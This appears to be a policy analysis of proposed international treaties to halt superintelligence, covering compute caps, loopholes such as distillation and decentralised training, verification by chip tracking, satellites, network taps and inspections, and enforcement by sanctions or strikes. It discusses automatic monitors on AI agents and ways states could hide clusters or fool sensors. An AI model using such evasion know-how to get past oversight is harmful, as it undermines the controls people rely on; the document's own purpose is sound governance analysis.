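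After pre-training, developers build reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The MIRI agreement counts this as training and allows up to 10^23 FLOP of it on an older model, an amount that sixteen unmonitored chips could perform in six months. A cheat could therefore download a model already trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP and improve it, which would be much quicker than training one from scratch. The agreement requires approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP, but its definitions don't cover how to count a series of smaller runs on the same model.

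Distillation avoids the limit in another way. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, and only the small model's training counts toward the limit. The agreement would leave the larger models in use, so developers would have plenty to distill from. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate to isolate the effect of a model's own training. MIRI's post includes them, which makes more sense for a treaty, because a cheat would use whatever help was available. However, distillation is less worrying if it explains most catch-up progress. As another commenter pointed out, catching up would then depend on someone having first trained a larger model, and the treaty would stop new ones from being trained.

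Decentralised training would spread one run over many small sites. Ten groups of 16 chips could together reach 10^24 FLOP in six months if they lost no time to slow connections. This would be illegal under the agreement, which treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are and restricts research into such methods. That research would also threaten inspections of large sites, where Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables. In 2025, chips connected this way could run models but not train them. Better methods for training over slow connections would let them do both. Reinforcement learning already reduces the difference between training and running models, because much of the work consists of generating answers.

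When chips can no longer be used for one kind of work, their owners soon use them for another. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted research on Astra, its most capable model, for security reasons. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. A treaty that stopped large training runs but left the chips running would also free a great deal of computing power for uses the limit doesn't cover.

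### Whether existing models could stay in use

The MIRI agreement lets existing models stay in use on the assumption, made in August 2025, that they could not contribute much to building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that if AI could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control its use as well, because such systems might find better methods fast enough to make up for the limits on hardware.

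Evidence from 2026 makes the assumption harder to rely on. In September, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for each day they worked themselves, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly cautions that this measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed human intervention, and people still set the priorities.

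Anthropic published a different measure that month, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this share is 26%, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work and does none of it with full autonomy. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports that the company took about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude models rate them. A company's model rating its own work is weak evidence for the exact percentage, but the rise since February is large.

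Neither set of figures shows that research as a whole has become twice as fast. If Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else changed, the remaining work would take 74% of the original time, a speed-up of 1.35 times. If people also worked twice as fast on the tasks where Claude collaborates, the total would fall to about 42% of the original time, a speed-up of 2.4 times. The percentages are consistent with both cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives one reason to expect the lower speed-up, which is that human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. OpenAI also expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity, partly because experiments need computing power.

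Current models have not replaced AI researchers, but "substantially automate" is a lower threshold. Negotiators could not safely assume that the models in use when a treaty took effect would still be below that threshold.

The research ban would still apply, since it covers research by programs as well as people. But research by programs would be harder to detect, because the agreement's checks on research mainly track people. Anthropic alone had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. A small team could direct thousands of such agents without hiring anyone whose absence from another job would attract attention.

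Those agents need data centres, so inspectors would know where to look. Anthropic passes every agent action through an automatic monitor before it takes effect, and in August the monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A developer can therefore monitor agents on this scale when it runs its own models and wants to watch them. A treaty would need monitors that could distinguish forbidden AI research from ordinary programming, in companies that might want to hide the research. Scher and colleagues concede that checking for such research would be much harder than checking that nobody is training a new model. Monitors in data centres would also miss people who run openly released models on 16 chips of their own.

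A cap on training would slow automated research somewhat, because AI agents could not freely test their ideas in large training runs. If many improvements show their value only at large scale, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests, agents limited to small experiments would miss some of the best ones.

### How to keep a limit useful

Even an imperfect ban on research could prolong a halt. If it reduced the yearly factor from 3 to 1.5, a hundredfold loss would take 11 years instead of four. A 20-year halt would require a factor below about 1.26. To achieve that, the ban would have to prevent about four fifths of the halvings in compute if the current factor is 3, or seven eighths if it is 6.

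Epoch AI suggests that much of the progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. The MIRI agreement covers methods of selecting and generating training data, but data can also improve without any AI research. For example, a publisher that commissioned thousands of clear solutions to hard mathematical problems for its textbooks would also be producing excellent training material.

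Lowering the threshold each year is simpler to write into a treaty, but under the MIRI agreement either the United States or China could block a lasting reduction. If the yearly reduction were automatic and the council could suspend it only by consensus, either country could instead block a suspension.

The council would also have to know how fast methods were improving. Ho and colleagues tested a way to use benchmark scores to detect a sudden acceleration. In simulations, it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of the cases where the pace had not changed. The method also depends on a steady supply of new models, which a halt would mostly cut off. Scher and colleagues hope that monitored runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would keep the technical body at least partly informed.

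Limits based on ability would not rely on computing power, which becomes a less accurate proxy for ability over time, but they would require predicting what a model will be able to do and choosing which abilities to measure, and both are difficult. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a test of programming than its general score predicted, and programming is one of the skills that matter most for automating AI research. A ceiling on general ability could therefore allow a model with dangerous skills, so the tests would have to measure those skills directly.

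The two kinds of limit work better together. Training compute can determine which developers must accept inspectors before they start training, and tests during training can determine whether they may continue. The combination would still miss a dangerous model trained with too little compute to require inspection, and algorithmic progress would make such a model easier to build each year.

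## Detecting secret projects and verifying compliance

A limit on AI restrains a state only if other states can find out whether it is complying. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) groups these methods by what they require. National technical means, such as satellites, need little or no cooperation from the suspected state, while inspections need its permission. A third group depends on rules about advanced chips.

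### What each design requires states to see

Deterrence by sabotage relies mostly on national technical means. As Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser note in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), a state must locate its rival's computing power. It must also judge how close the rival's research is to running without people, an ill-defined point that satellites do little to detect. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues doubt that espionage and cyberattacks could give a state reliable, continuous knowledge of what a rival's data centres are computing.

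Under a treaty that caps training, the questions are narrower and the members can agree to help answer them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, divide the task into four checks:

- the chips really did the work that their owner declared;
- the declared work followed the rules;
- known data centres did no other large-scale work;
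- nobody has a large hidden cluster.

A cheater needs to evade only one of these checks. If inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 40% of hidden clusters, a careful cheater would build a hidden cluster.

A consortium with a monopoly needs the last two checks most, since nobody outside it may carry out a large training run for any purpose. Harack and colleagues think states can already verify projects in which they pool resources, because the members can see how the project uses their contributions. But that covers only the joint laboratory, and the ban on outside work requires the same checks as a treaty. In MacAskill's allied consortium, the members would also have to decide whether China was still in good standing, and if China refused to admit inspectors, they might have to judge this from outside the country.

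### Following the chips

Advanced AI chips depend on a few suppliers, so governments could track new chips from the factory onwards. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think this concentration makes tracking feasible, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to follow. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest possible hidden cluster. But knowing who owns the chips does not necessarily reveal where they are. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covered only 15% of the chips, although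 Epoch AI was looking only for large sites.

Chips can escape tracking through smuggling. According to Epoch AI, the *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips between April and July 2025. American prosecutors have also accused employees of the server company Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, some of which went to China. At $30,000 each, $2.5 billion would buy about 83,000 chips, which could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than nine hours.

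These smuggling cases arose under export controls that China never accepted. If both governments wanted a treaty to work, they could search for smugglers together. But a government that meant to cheat could use the same smugglers and would know which investigations to obstruct.

### Finding hidden data centres

Researchers already use satellites to find data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how Epoch AI combines satellite images with building permits and other public records. This is useful because existing lists of data centres vary in accuracy.

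Cooling equipment is the main visible sign of a data centre. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts, and its cooling plant looks out of place on a fairly small building. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an automatic classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites. There may be only 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in the world, but millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a site with 100 H100s.

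The table combines their findings with the time each cluster would need to reach two proposed training limits. It assumes, as before, that training uses 40% of each chip's 10^15 operations a second.

| H100-equivalents | What outsiders could see | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large site, difficult but not impossible to hide | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
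| 10,000 | Unusual cooling plant, mostly detectable unless someone conceals it | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment similar to a hospital's | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | No distinctive signs | 9.5 months | 790 years |

A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need eight years to exceed Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP, but only three days to exceed MIRI's lower limit. The higher cap is therefore much easier to verify, at least until better methods let small clusters train dangerous models.

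Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that states cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They admit that their estimate of what satellites can detect rests on a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may detect more. Teague and colleagues consider the seabed a comparatively unlikely hiding place because large training runs need frequent hands-on repairs.

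Under MIRI's agreement, authorities are expected to find clusters of 100 chips within 100 days. Satellites could not do this, so the authorities would have to rely on declarations, sales records, informants and police work. Scher and colleagues suggest that national agencies conduct most of the interviews and run sting operations against people who trade in unmonitored chips, while international inspectors make spot checks. The United States and China would then each have to trust that the other was really looking. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the two governments could confirm this, which may be harder than detecting the chips.

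### Checking what known chips are doing

After inspectors locate a cluster, they still have to establish what it is computing. Some of the evidence could come from the chips. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which could keep a record of the chip's work. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. An inspector could use it to test a company's model without being able to copy the model.

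Nvidia and other companies offer versions of confidential computing. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. The pilot is encouraging, but everyone involved wanted it to succeed, and a government hiding a forbidden project would try to defeat the system. In 2024 alone, researchers discovered 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's technologies of this kind.

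Manufacturers usually cannot fix a flaw in a chip's physical design once the chip is made. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. At the same price per chip, replacing all 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count would cost about $600 billion. Harack and colleagues write that new security features would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips.

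Separate monitoring devices would avoid much of this expense. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* describes devices that copy the data travelling through a network without interrupting it. Engineers can add them to existing data centres, and inspectors could compare the copied traffic with what the owner declared. The most thorough version would record everything that passes between individual chips, but would require manufacturers to redesign some of the surrounding hardware.

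Other devices would measure electricity use and similar signals to check whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. These measurements are imprecise. If sensors at a site with 100,000 chips had a 5% margin of error, the owner could divert the equivalent of 5,000 chips without setting off an alarm and reach 10^24 FLOP in about six days. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend such methods where a small amount of undeclared work would not matter much.

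The paper's six methods are designed for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for three months would perform about 6 × 10^24 operations, six times MIRI's limit. The paper is therefore good evidence that states could eventually supervise frontier projects, but weaker evidence that they could verify compliance with the strictest treaty.

MIRI's treaty would fall back on switching off chips whose use can't be verified, since it is far easier to confirm that a data centre is idle than to establish what it is computing. Less reliable verification would therefore mean more idle chips and more legal AI use lost.

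### What people can reveal

Large AI projects need many employees, any of whom might report a violation. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, excluding the people who build and maintain data centres. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a forbidden project, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94%. For a team of 30, it would be 26%.

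Real employees do not decide independently whether to talk, because a government could choose loyal people, watch them closely and threaten their families, which would make them all less willing to talk at the same time. Rewards, anonymous reporting and regular private meetings with inspectors would help. Interviews might also expose people who do not intend to confess, because a large group may struggle to tell the same false story.

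AI could weaken these methods by letting a smaller team do the work. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could require AI agents to refuse forbidden research and report it. Someone in a secret project would then have to remove that behaviour, and could become a witness. This would make a secret project harder, but would not be enough to stop a state that was already breaking a treaty.

National intelligence agencies can recruit sources without the other government's permission. They are also important to formal inspections because they can tell inspectors where to look. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from these agencies.

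### How ready the methods are

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain tracking | Feasible for new chips | Chips already sold or smuggled |
| Satellites and power records | In use for large sites | Small or concealed sites |
| Inspections | Long nuclear precedent | Inspectors must know where to go |
| Security features in chips | Partly available, with new features years away | Design flaws and distrust of manufacturers |
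| Network taps and sensors | Perhaps months of focused work for the first devices | Incomplete coverage and measurement error |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Available at short notice | Small, loyal teams |
| National intelligence | In use | Other states cannot easily check its claims |

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. This forecast is fairly demanding because it assumes that developers can train models across many small sites, that methods improve quickly, and that governments commit to the work. If governments start only in a crisis, they will at first have to rely on inspectors, informants and idle chips.

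Engineers have begun to combine the technical methods. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by MIRI, describes a design for governments that do not trust each other's chips. Network taps would record what a data centre did, and inspectors would have a random sample of the work repeated on several kinds of hardware. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that people working on such a system have mostly agreed on a minimal first version. The system is still some way from being tested against attacks by a hostile intelligence agency.

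Inspectors can keep their workload manageable by checking a random sample of a data centre's records. If 1% of the records are false, checking 300 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are in total.

Using several methods together would catch more violations. If three independent methods each catch half of all violations, together they catch 87.5%. But whistleblowing, interviews and spying could all fail for the same reason, such as effective counterintelligence, so it would be better to combine one of them with a technical method.

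### What an alarm is worth

Suppose governments have a list of 1,000 suspicious sites, 50 of which hide violations. A detection method that catches 80% of violations and raises a false alarm at 10% of innocent sites would flag 40 sites with violations and 95 innocent ones. Only about 30% of the 135 alarms would be correct.

Under a treaty, officials can respond to an alarm by checking again. Baker and colleagues suggest that they first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and move to closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown only if doubts remain. If inspections of the 135 sites were as accurate as the first method and made independent errors, inspectors would confirm 32 violations and wrongly accuse nine or ten sites, so about 77% of their accusations would be correct. They would also wrongly clear eight violations, bringing the total missed to 18 of the original 50.

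A state that relies on deterrence may have to decide whether to attack at the first sign of a forbidden project. In the earlier example of MAIM, an attack had a 60% chance of preventing a loss of 100 and provoked retaliation that caused a loss of 40. If there is only a 30% chance that the project exists, the attack prevents an expected loss of 18, which is less than the loss from retaliation. The state should hold back until it is at least two thirds certain that the project exists, which gives a builder a strong reason to hide it.

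A more frightened state would act on weaker evidence. If it expected to lose 300, the same alarm would justify an attack, even though the target would probably be innocent. So deterrence can fail if a cautious state ignores a real project or a frightened state attacks a project that doesn't exist. The state could ask for an inspection first, but without a treaty its rival has no duty to agree.

False alarms would remain a problem even if a treaty worked well. If 1% of the suspicious sites hid violations, 7.5% of the alarms would be real. Inspectors would spend most of their time visiting sites with no violations, and governments might gradually stop taking alarms seriously.

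A refusal to admit inspectors can be stronger evidence of a violation than the alarm that prompted the inspection. If 60% of cheats refused an inspection after an alarm but only 5% of innocent owners did, about 83% of refusals would come from cheats. If 30% of innocent owners refused because they had legitimate secrets to protect, that share would drop to 46%. Protecting secrets during inspections would therefore make cheats easier to catch, because innocent owners would have less reason to refuse.

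### Openness and secrecy

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that arms control monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. If no form of monitoring does both, the states keep arming even though each would prefer a treaty. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where American intelligence agencies used UN inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, so his government's fear of inspectors had some basis.

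AI inspections could expose model weights, training methods and military projects. One way to limit this is for chip owners to give inspectors *cryptographic commitments* while the chips are running. A commitment is a short code calculated from a set of data. It doesn't reveal the data, but any change to the data would produce a different code. If inspectors later asked to check a particular record, they could confirm that the owner had not altered it.

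Harack and colleagues propose doing the check in a neutral data centre, which the parties would build and guard together. The owner would bring the data, the inspectors would bring their tests, and only the results would leave. If each result is either a pass or a fail, a million tests reveal at most 125 kilobytes. The weights of a large model can take up a terabyte, eight million times as much, so inspectors could not feasibly steal them this way. But a valuable training method might fit into a paragraph, so the owner would still want limits on what the inspectors could test for.

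A government could also use the monitoring equipment for spying or hide a means of sabotage inside it. Baker and colleagues recommend using simple, public designs that both sides examine, and taking apart randomly chosen devices to look for additions. Even this would require considerable cooperation. Hatz describes research by Ding, which found that sharing the more complex nuclear safety technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust.

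Locations are harder to keep secret than data, because inspectors cannot visit a site without knowing where it is. A register of data centres would also give an attacker a list of targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same danger, but both also had missiles hidden in submarines. A country that had moved nearly all its AI chips to declared sites, as MIRI's agreement requires, would have no comparable hidden reserve.

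Supporters of MAIM would welcome this vulnerability, but armed forces that relied on the same data centres would not. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI facilities away from sensitive military sites, and studying whether inspectors could monitor portable data centres whose location stays secret. Portable data centres might reassure the armed forces, but they would also put legal clusters in the kind of small, inconspicuous units that inspectors would be searching for.

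States could also delay inspections until their secrets had lost some value, but under a strict cap on training compute the delay would have to be short. If a declared site with 10,000 chips can pass 10^24 FLOP in three days, inspectors who see its records a month later will discover the violation weeks after the model was trained.

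## Enforcing a ban on states that refuse or withdraw

Inspectors have no right to enter a country that has not signed the treaty, and a worldwide ban would fail if even one country outside it built superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to get nearly every other state to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, imposing sanctions. Their draft also sets out what members may do if that fails.

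### Denying chips to outsiders

The simplest way to pressure an outsider is to refuse to sell it the hardware. MAGIC's export controls would cover chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment. Hausenloy and colleagues hope that membership will also attract states that would otherwise have no say in AI development, but they do not specify the rules for enforcing the ban.

The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is stricter. It would deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members by default. Even sales of chipmaking equipment between members would need approval, based partly on the risk that the buyer might later withdraw. Members would also need permission to sell non-members any other chip made with a 28-nanometre process or a more advanced one. That includes the processors in nearly all modern smartphones, so a country that refused to sign could lose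 access to much more than AI.

The effect of an embargo would depend on which country stayed out. A country without a chip industry would have to rely on smuggled chips and those it already owned. If it had 10,000 H100s, it could still pass MIRI's training limit in about three days, but it would struggle to build a much larger cluster. China makes some of its own AI chips, so an embargo would slow it down without stopping it. If the United States stayed out, the coalition would lack the country whose companies design most of the world's AI chips.

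### Trade measures in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best evidence that trade measures can help make a treaty universal. Members had to stop importing ozone-destroying gases from non-members, and later had to stop exporting to them as well. The restrictions also covered products containing the gases, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.

The protocol could take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. The trade measures therefore covered a large market from the start, and each new member made it more expensive to stay out. Suppose a country saves 30 a year by staying out, and each year it exports 100 worth of the goods that members would refuse to buy from non-members. Staying out leaves it worse off once members make up more than 30% of its market for those goods.

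Members also gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 they created a fund to help pay their costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined, and countries have since phased out about 98% of the substances. Nobody can say how much of this success came from the trade measures, because the fund and the availability of substitutes also helped.

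The task would be harder for an AI treaty. In the example, the outsider saves 30 no matter how many countries join, but an outsider building superintelligence would gain more as others joined, because it would have fewer competitors. Also, a small country that kept using the gases did little harm to the ozone layer, whereas one superintelligence could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

The protocol let members trade normally with a non-member that showed it was following the rules, and that provision would still be worth copying. MacAskill's offer of "good standing" is similar, and it would give a government that disliked the treaty's politics a reason to accept its limits.

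### From a complaint to an attack

If one member of MIRI's agreement suspects another of cheating, Article XI gives the accused state 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the accuser is not satisfied, it can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, and the accused must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision. Even if the council decides immediately, the process can take six days, long enough for a hidden cluster of 5,000 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP.

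If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". Under Article XII, Protective Actions include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware.

Any member may attack alone, without the council's recommendation, on "credible evidence" that a state or another actor is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. The target can be a non-member. The attack must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, so the attacker should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. In emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", the draft waives the need to try other measures first, and almost any government that feared superintelligence could claim to be in such a situation.

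The attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, though it may delay this for security reasons. It may not use the action to take territory or change a government. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the chips, or the attacker decides that the threat is over. Other members promise not to retaliate if the action follows these rules.

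The website's version has almost the same rules on force but a different council.

| Decision | Scher and colleagues | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
|---|---|---|
| Order a challenge inspection | The United States and China must agree | Majority of a 15-member council |
| Find a violation | The United States and China must agree | Majority of the council |
| Attack a project | Any one member | Any one member |
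| Review the attack afterwards | The United States and China | The council, which reports to all members |

Neither version defines "credible evidence" or requires anyone other than the attacker to examine it before an attack. Unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a company that secretly trained a model with half the compute used for DeepSeek-R1 could have its data centre attacked, provided that the attack was a proportionate last resort.

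### What the agreement adds to the threat of sabotage

Scher and colleagues say that deterrence is central to making their agreement work, and that they wrote the threat into Article XII to make the incentives clear and limit misuse. The agreement improves on MAIM's unwritten threat in several ways, but none makes an attack safe.

First, the agreement defines a violation more clearly than MAIM does. Under MAIM, a rival has to judge whether AI research has started to run without people, while under the agreement it can look for a model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP or a hidden cluster larger than 16 H100s. Either may be hard to detect, but the two sides would at least know what counts as a violation.

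The complaints procedure also gives an innocent state a chance to explain itself, which an anonymous cyberattack does not. It would be most useful early in a dispute, while the accuser still had time to wait for an answer.

A coalition can also impose penalties that a single rival could not. In the earlier example of MAIM, the builder went ahead despite a 60% chance that sabotage would succeed, and an extra penalty of more than 30 would have deterred it. Sanctions could provide that penalty. But if a state with superintelligence could ignore sanctions, they would hurt the builder only in the 60% of cases where its project failed, so the penalty would have to be more than 50.

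### Withdrawal and the example of North Korea

Under Article XV of MIRI's agreement, a state may withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice and spend that time removing its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or making them permanently unusable. After leaving, it would still face Protective Actions if it worked towards superintelligence.

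In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke recommends that states give only four months' notice before withdrawing. He imagines an outsider that has obtained enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members with a longer notice period might not be free to respond in time. He also thinks states are more likely to break an agreement if they have no acceptable way to leave it.

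The disagreement arises because Finke assumes that members may be unable to stop the outsider and will want to stay ahead of it, whereas Scher and colleagues expect members to stop it and so see no reason to let anyone rejoin the race. Scher and colleagues' rule fits better with the belief that any superintelligence would be fatal, but it requires governments to rely entirely on enforcement.

Neither notice period would restrain a government that decided to cheat openly. It could expel the inspectors, start training on its declared chips and exceed MIRI's limit within hours.

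North Korea shows how a state can make a treaty's notice period a formality. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1993, after inspectors asked to visit two suspected nuclear waste sites, it gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal, then suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. The United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon in 1994, but Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery. The two governments instead agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two new reactors.

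That deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. As Finke notes, the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea continued its weapons programme and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

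Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions that the Security Council imposed after North Korea's first nuclear test as a precedent for acting against a state that has withdrawn from a treaty. The sanctions show that the Council can still penalize such a state. But they came almost four years after North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it carried out five more tests by 2017. In 2022, China and Russia vetoed a proposal to tighten the sanctions.

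North Korea is the only country to have left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining. The world has so far survived these exceptions because other states can deter a country with a few dozen bombs. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, a single exception would be enough to make an AI ban fail.

### Whether an attack would be legal

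Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another. If a missile strike on a data centre would be illegal, a public threat to carry one out would generally be illegal too. This is a problem for MAIM, which depends on making such threats known.

In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list three exceptions to the ban on the use of force: consent by the target state, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence under Article 51 against an actual or imminent armed attack.

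MIRI's agreement relies on self-defence, and says that states may be justified in acting first because of how quickly the danger could develop. Corn and Jensen think China's AI development is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States, but they were writing about AI in general, and a project close to superintelligence would be a stronger case for self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that building superintelligence could be an act of war.

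The traditional test for striking first, which dates from a British attack on the American steamer *Caroline* in 1837, requires a threat so immediate that it leaves no time to deliberate. A training run that lasted months would give governments that time. A state that might accidentally lose control of its AI also has not decided to attack anyone. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor, although Israel claimed self-defence. The legal argument for striking a data centre would probably be weaker, because a reactor that could supply a bomb is a more familiar threat.

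#### Consent and the Security Council

Members of MIRI's agreement would accept in advance that a proper Protective Action is not aggression. This might count as consent, though a member under attack would probably claim that it had withdrawn its consent or that the attacker had broken the rules. A state that never signed the treaty has given no such consent, so Article XII has its weakest legal basis against outsiders, even though members would need it most against them.

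The Security Council could fill that gap. *Internet Attacks*, a 2001 framework for military rules of engagement online, notes that the Council can authorise force at a lower threshold than self-defence requires. The Council could declare that unauthorised work on superintelligence anywhere threatens international peace, and then bind every state, whether or not it had joined the treaty. In 2004 it similarly ordered all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups.

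A UN Security Council decision to authorise action against a state needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The Council could therefore authorise action against a small state without a powerful protector, but the United States and China would each veto action against themselves.

#### Cyberattacks and missiles

The law on cyberattacks is less settled. An opinion article in The National (2026) calls state-sponsored cyber warfare a legal grey area because governments have no clear rule for when a cyberattack counts as force. Corn and Jensen think that most cyber sabotage would not count as force, including secretly corrupting an AI system's training data. Such sabotage could still break the separate rule against intervention if it was meant to coerce another state on matters that state is entitled to decide for itself.

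For MAIM, this means that secret sabotage that merely slows a rival may be easier to defend legally than sabotage openly meant to make the rival change its policy, even though only open sabotage sends a clear warning. A treaty would help because when a state breaks a legal obligation, the injured states may respond with countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would otherwise be illegal. Members could use countermeasures against a cheating member, but not against an outsider that had never accepted the limit.

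The legal status of a missile strike would be much less open to dispute. Iran hit data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in 2026, and Just Security concluded that its bombardment of the two countries had undeniably started an armed conflict with them. A state outside the treaty would not have promised to refrain from reprisals, as members would under MIRI's proposal, and could itself claim self-defence if its data centre were attacked.

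### A joint project that every member could stop

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, the successor to MAGIC, combines pooled computing power with MAIM. Its international organisation would begin with existing training centres. The organisation's executive would resemble that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which former enemies used to put two industries essential to war under joint control in the early 1950s.

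The organisation would respond to violations in steps. It could cut a state off first from the most advanced models, then from all advanced models, and finally from computing power. Harsher penalties would need more votes. This would give members something to lose short of war, which the threat of sabotage alone does not.

Member states would also hold powers that the organisation could not take away. A minority of perhaps 30% could switch off the computing infrastructure remotely. As a last resort, a single state could attack the facilities, which would be located far from cities to limit casualties.

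The 30% threshold would make it hard for a majority to protect a dangerous project. But if all 193 UN members joined, any 58 could shut the system down, even in a dispute over trade or territory. In a founding group of ten states, three would be enough. A higher threshold would reduce the risk of blackmail but make it easier for powerful states to protect themselves.

The proposal is less convincing about states that refuse to join. The author suggests that countries such as France and Britain announce in advance that they might respond to unshared AGI with escalating measures, up to missile strikes. The author calls these announcements warnings rather than threats because their purpose is cooperation that would benefit everyone. But Article 2(4) of the UN Charter makes no exception for threats with a good purpose, and a country that receives such a warning might take it as a threat. The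 author is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

### Who enforces against the enforcers

In Scher and colleagues' version of the agreement, the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory and any finding against itself. If one of them cheated, the other could respond only by acting alone under Article XII. The agreement would therefore leave the two countries that matter most relying on the same threat of sabotage as MAIM, with the same danger of escalation.

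Weaker members would have less protection. Suppose the United States attacked a data centre in Brazil on evidence that turned out to be wrong. Brazil would have promised not to retaliate against a justified attack, and the council could not rule the attack unjustified without American agreement.

Governments have made serious mistakes with evidence of this kind. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that American investigators later concluded Iraq had largely abandoned. States may also exceed the limits on a Protective Action's purpose. A 1960 treaty let Greece, Turkey and Britain each act alone, but only to restore Cyprus's constitutional order. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in 1974 after a coup, and its troops are still in the north of the island.

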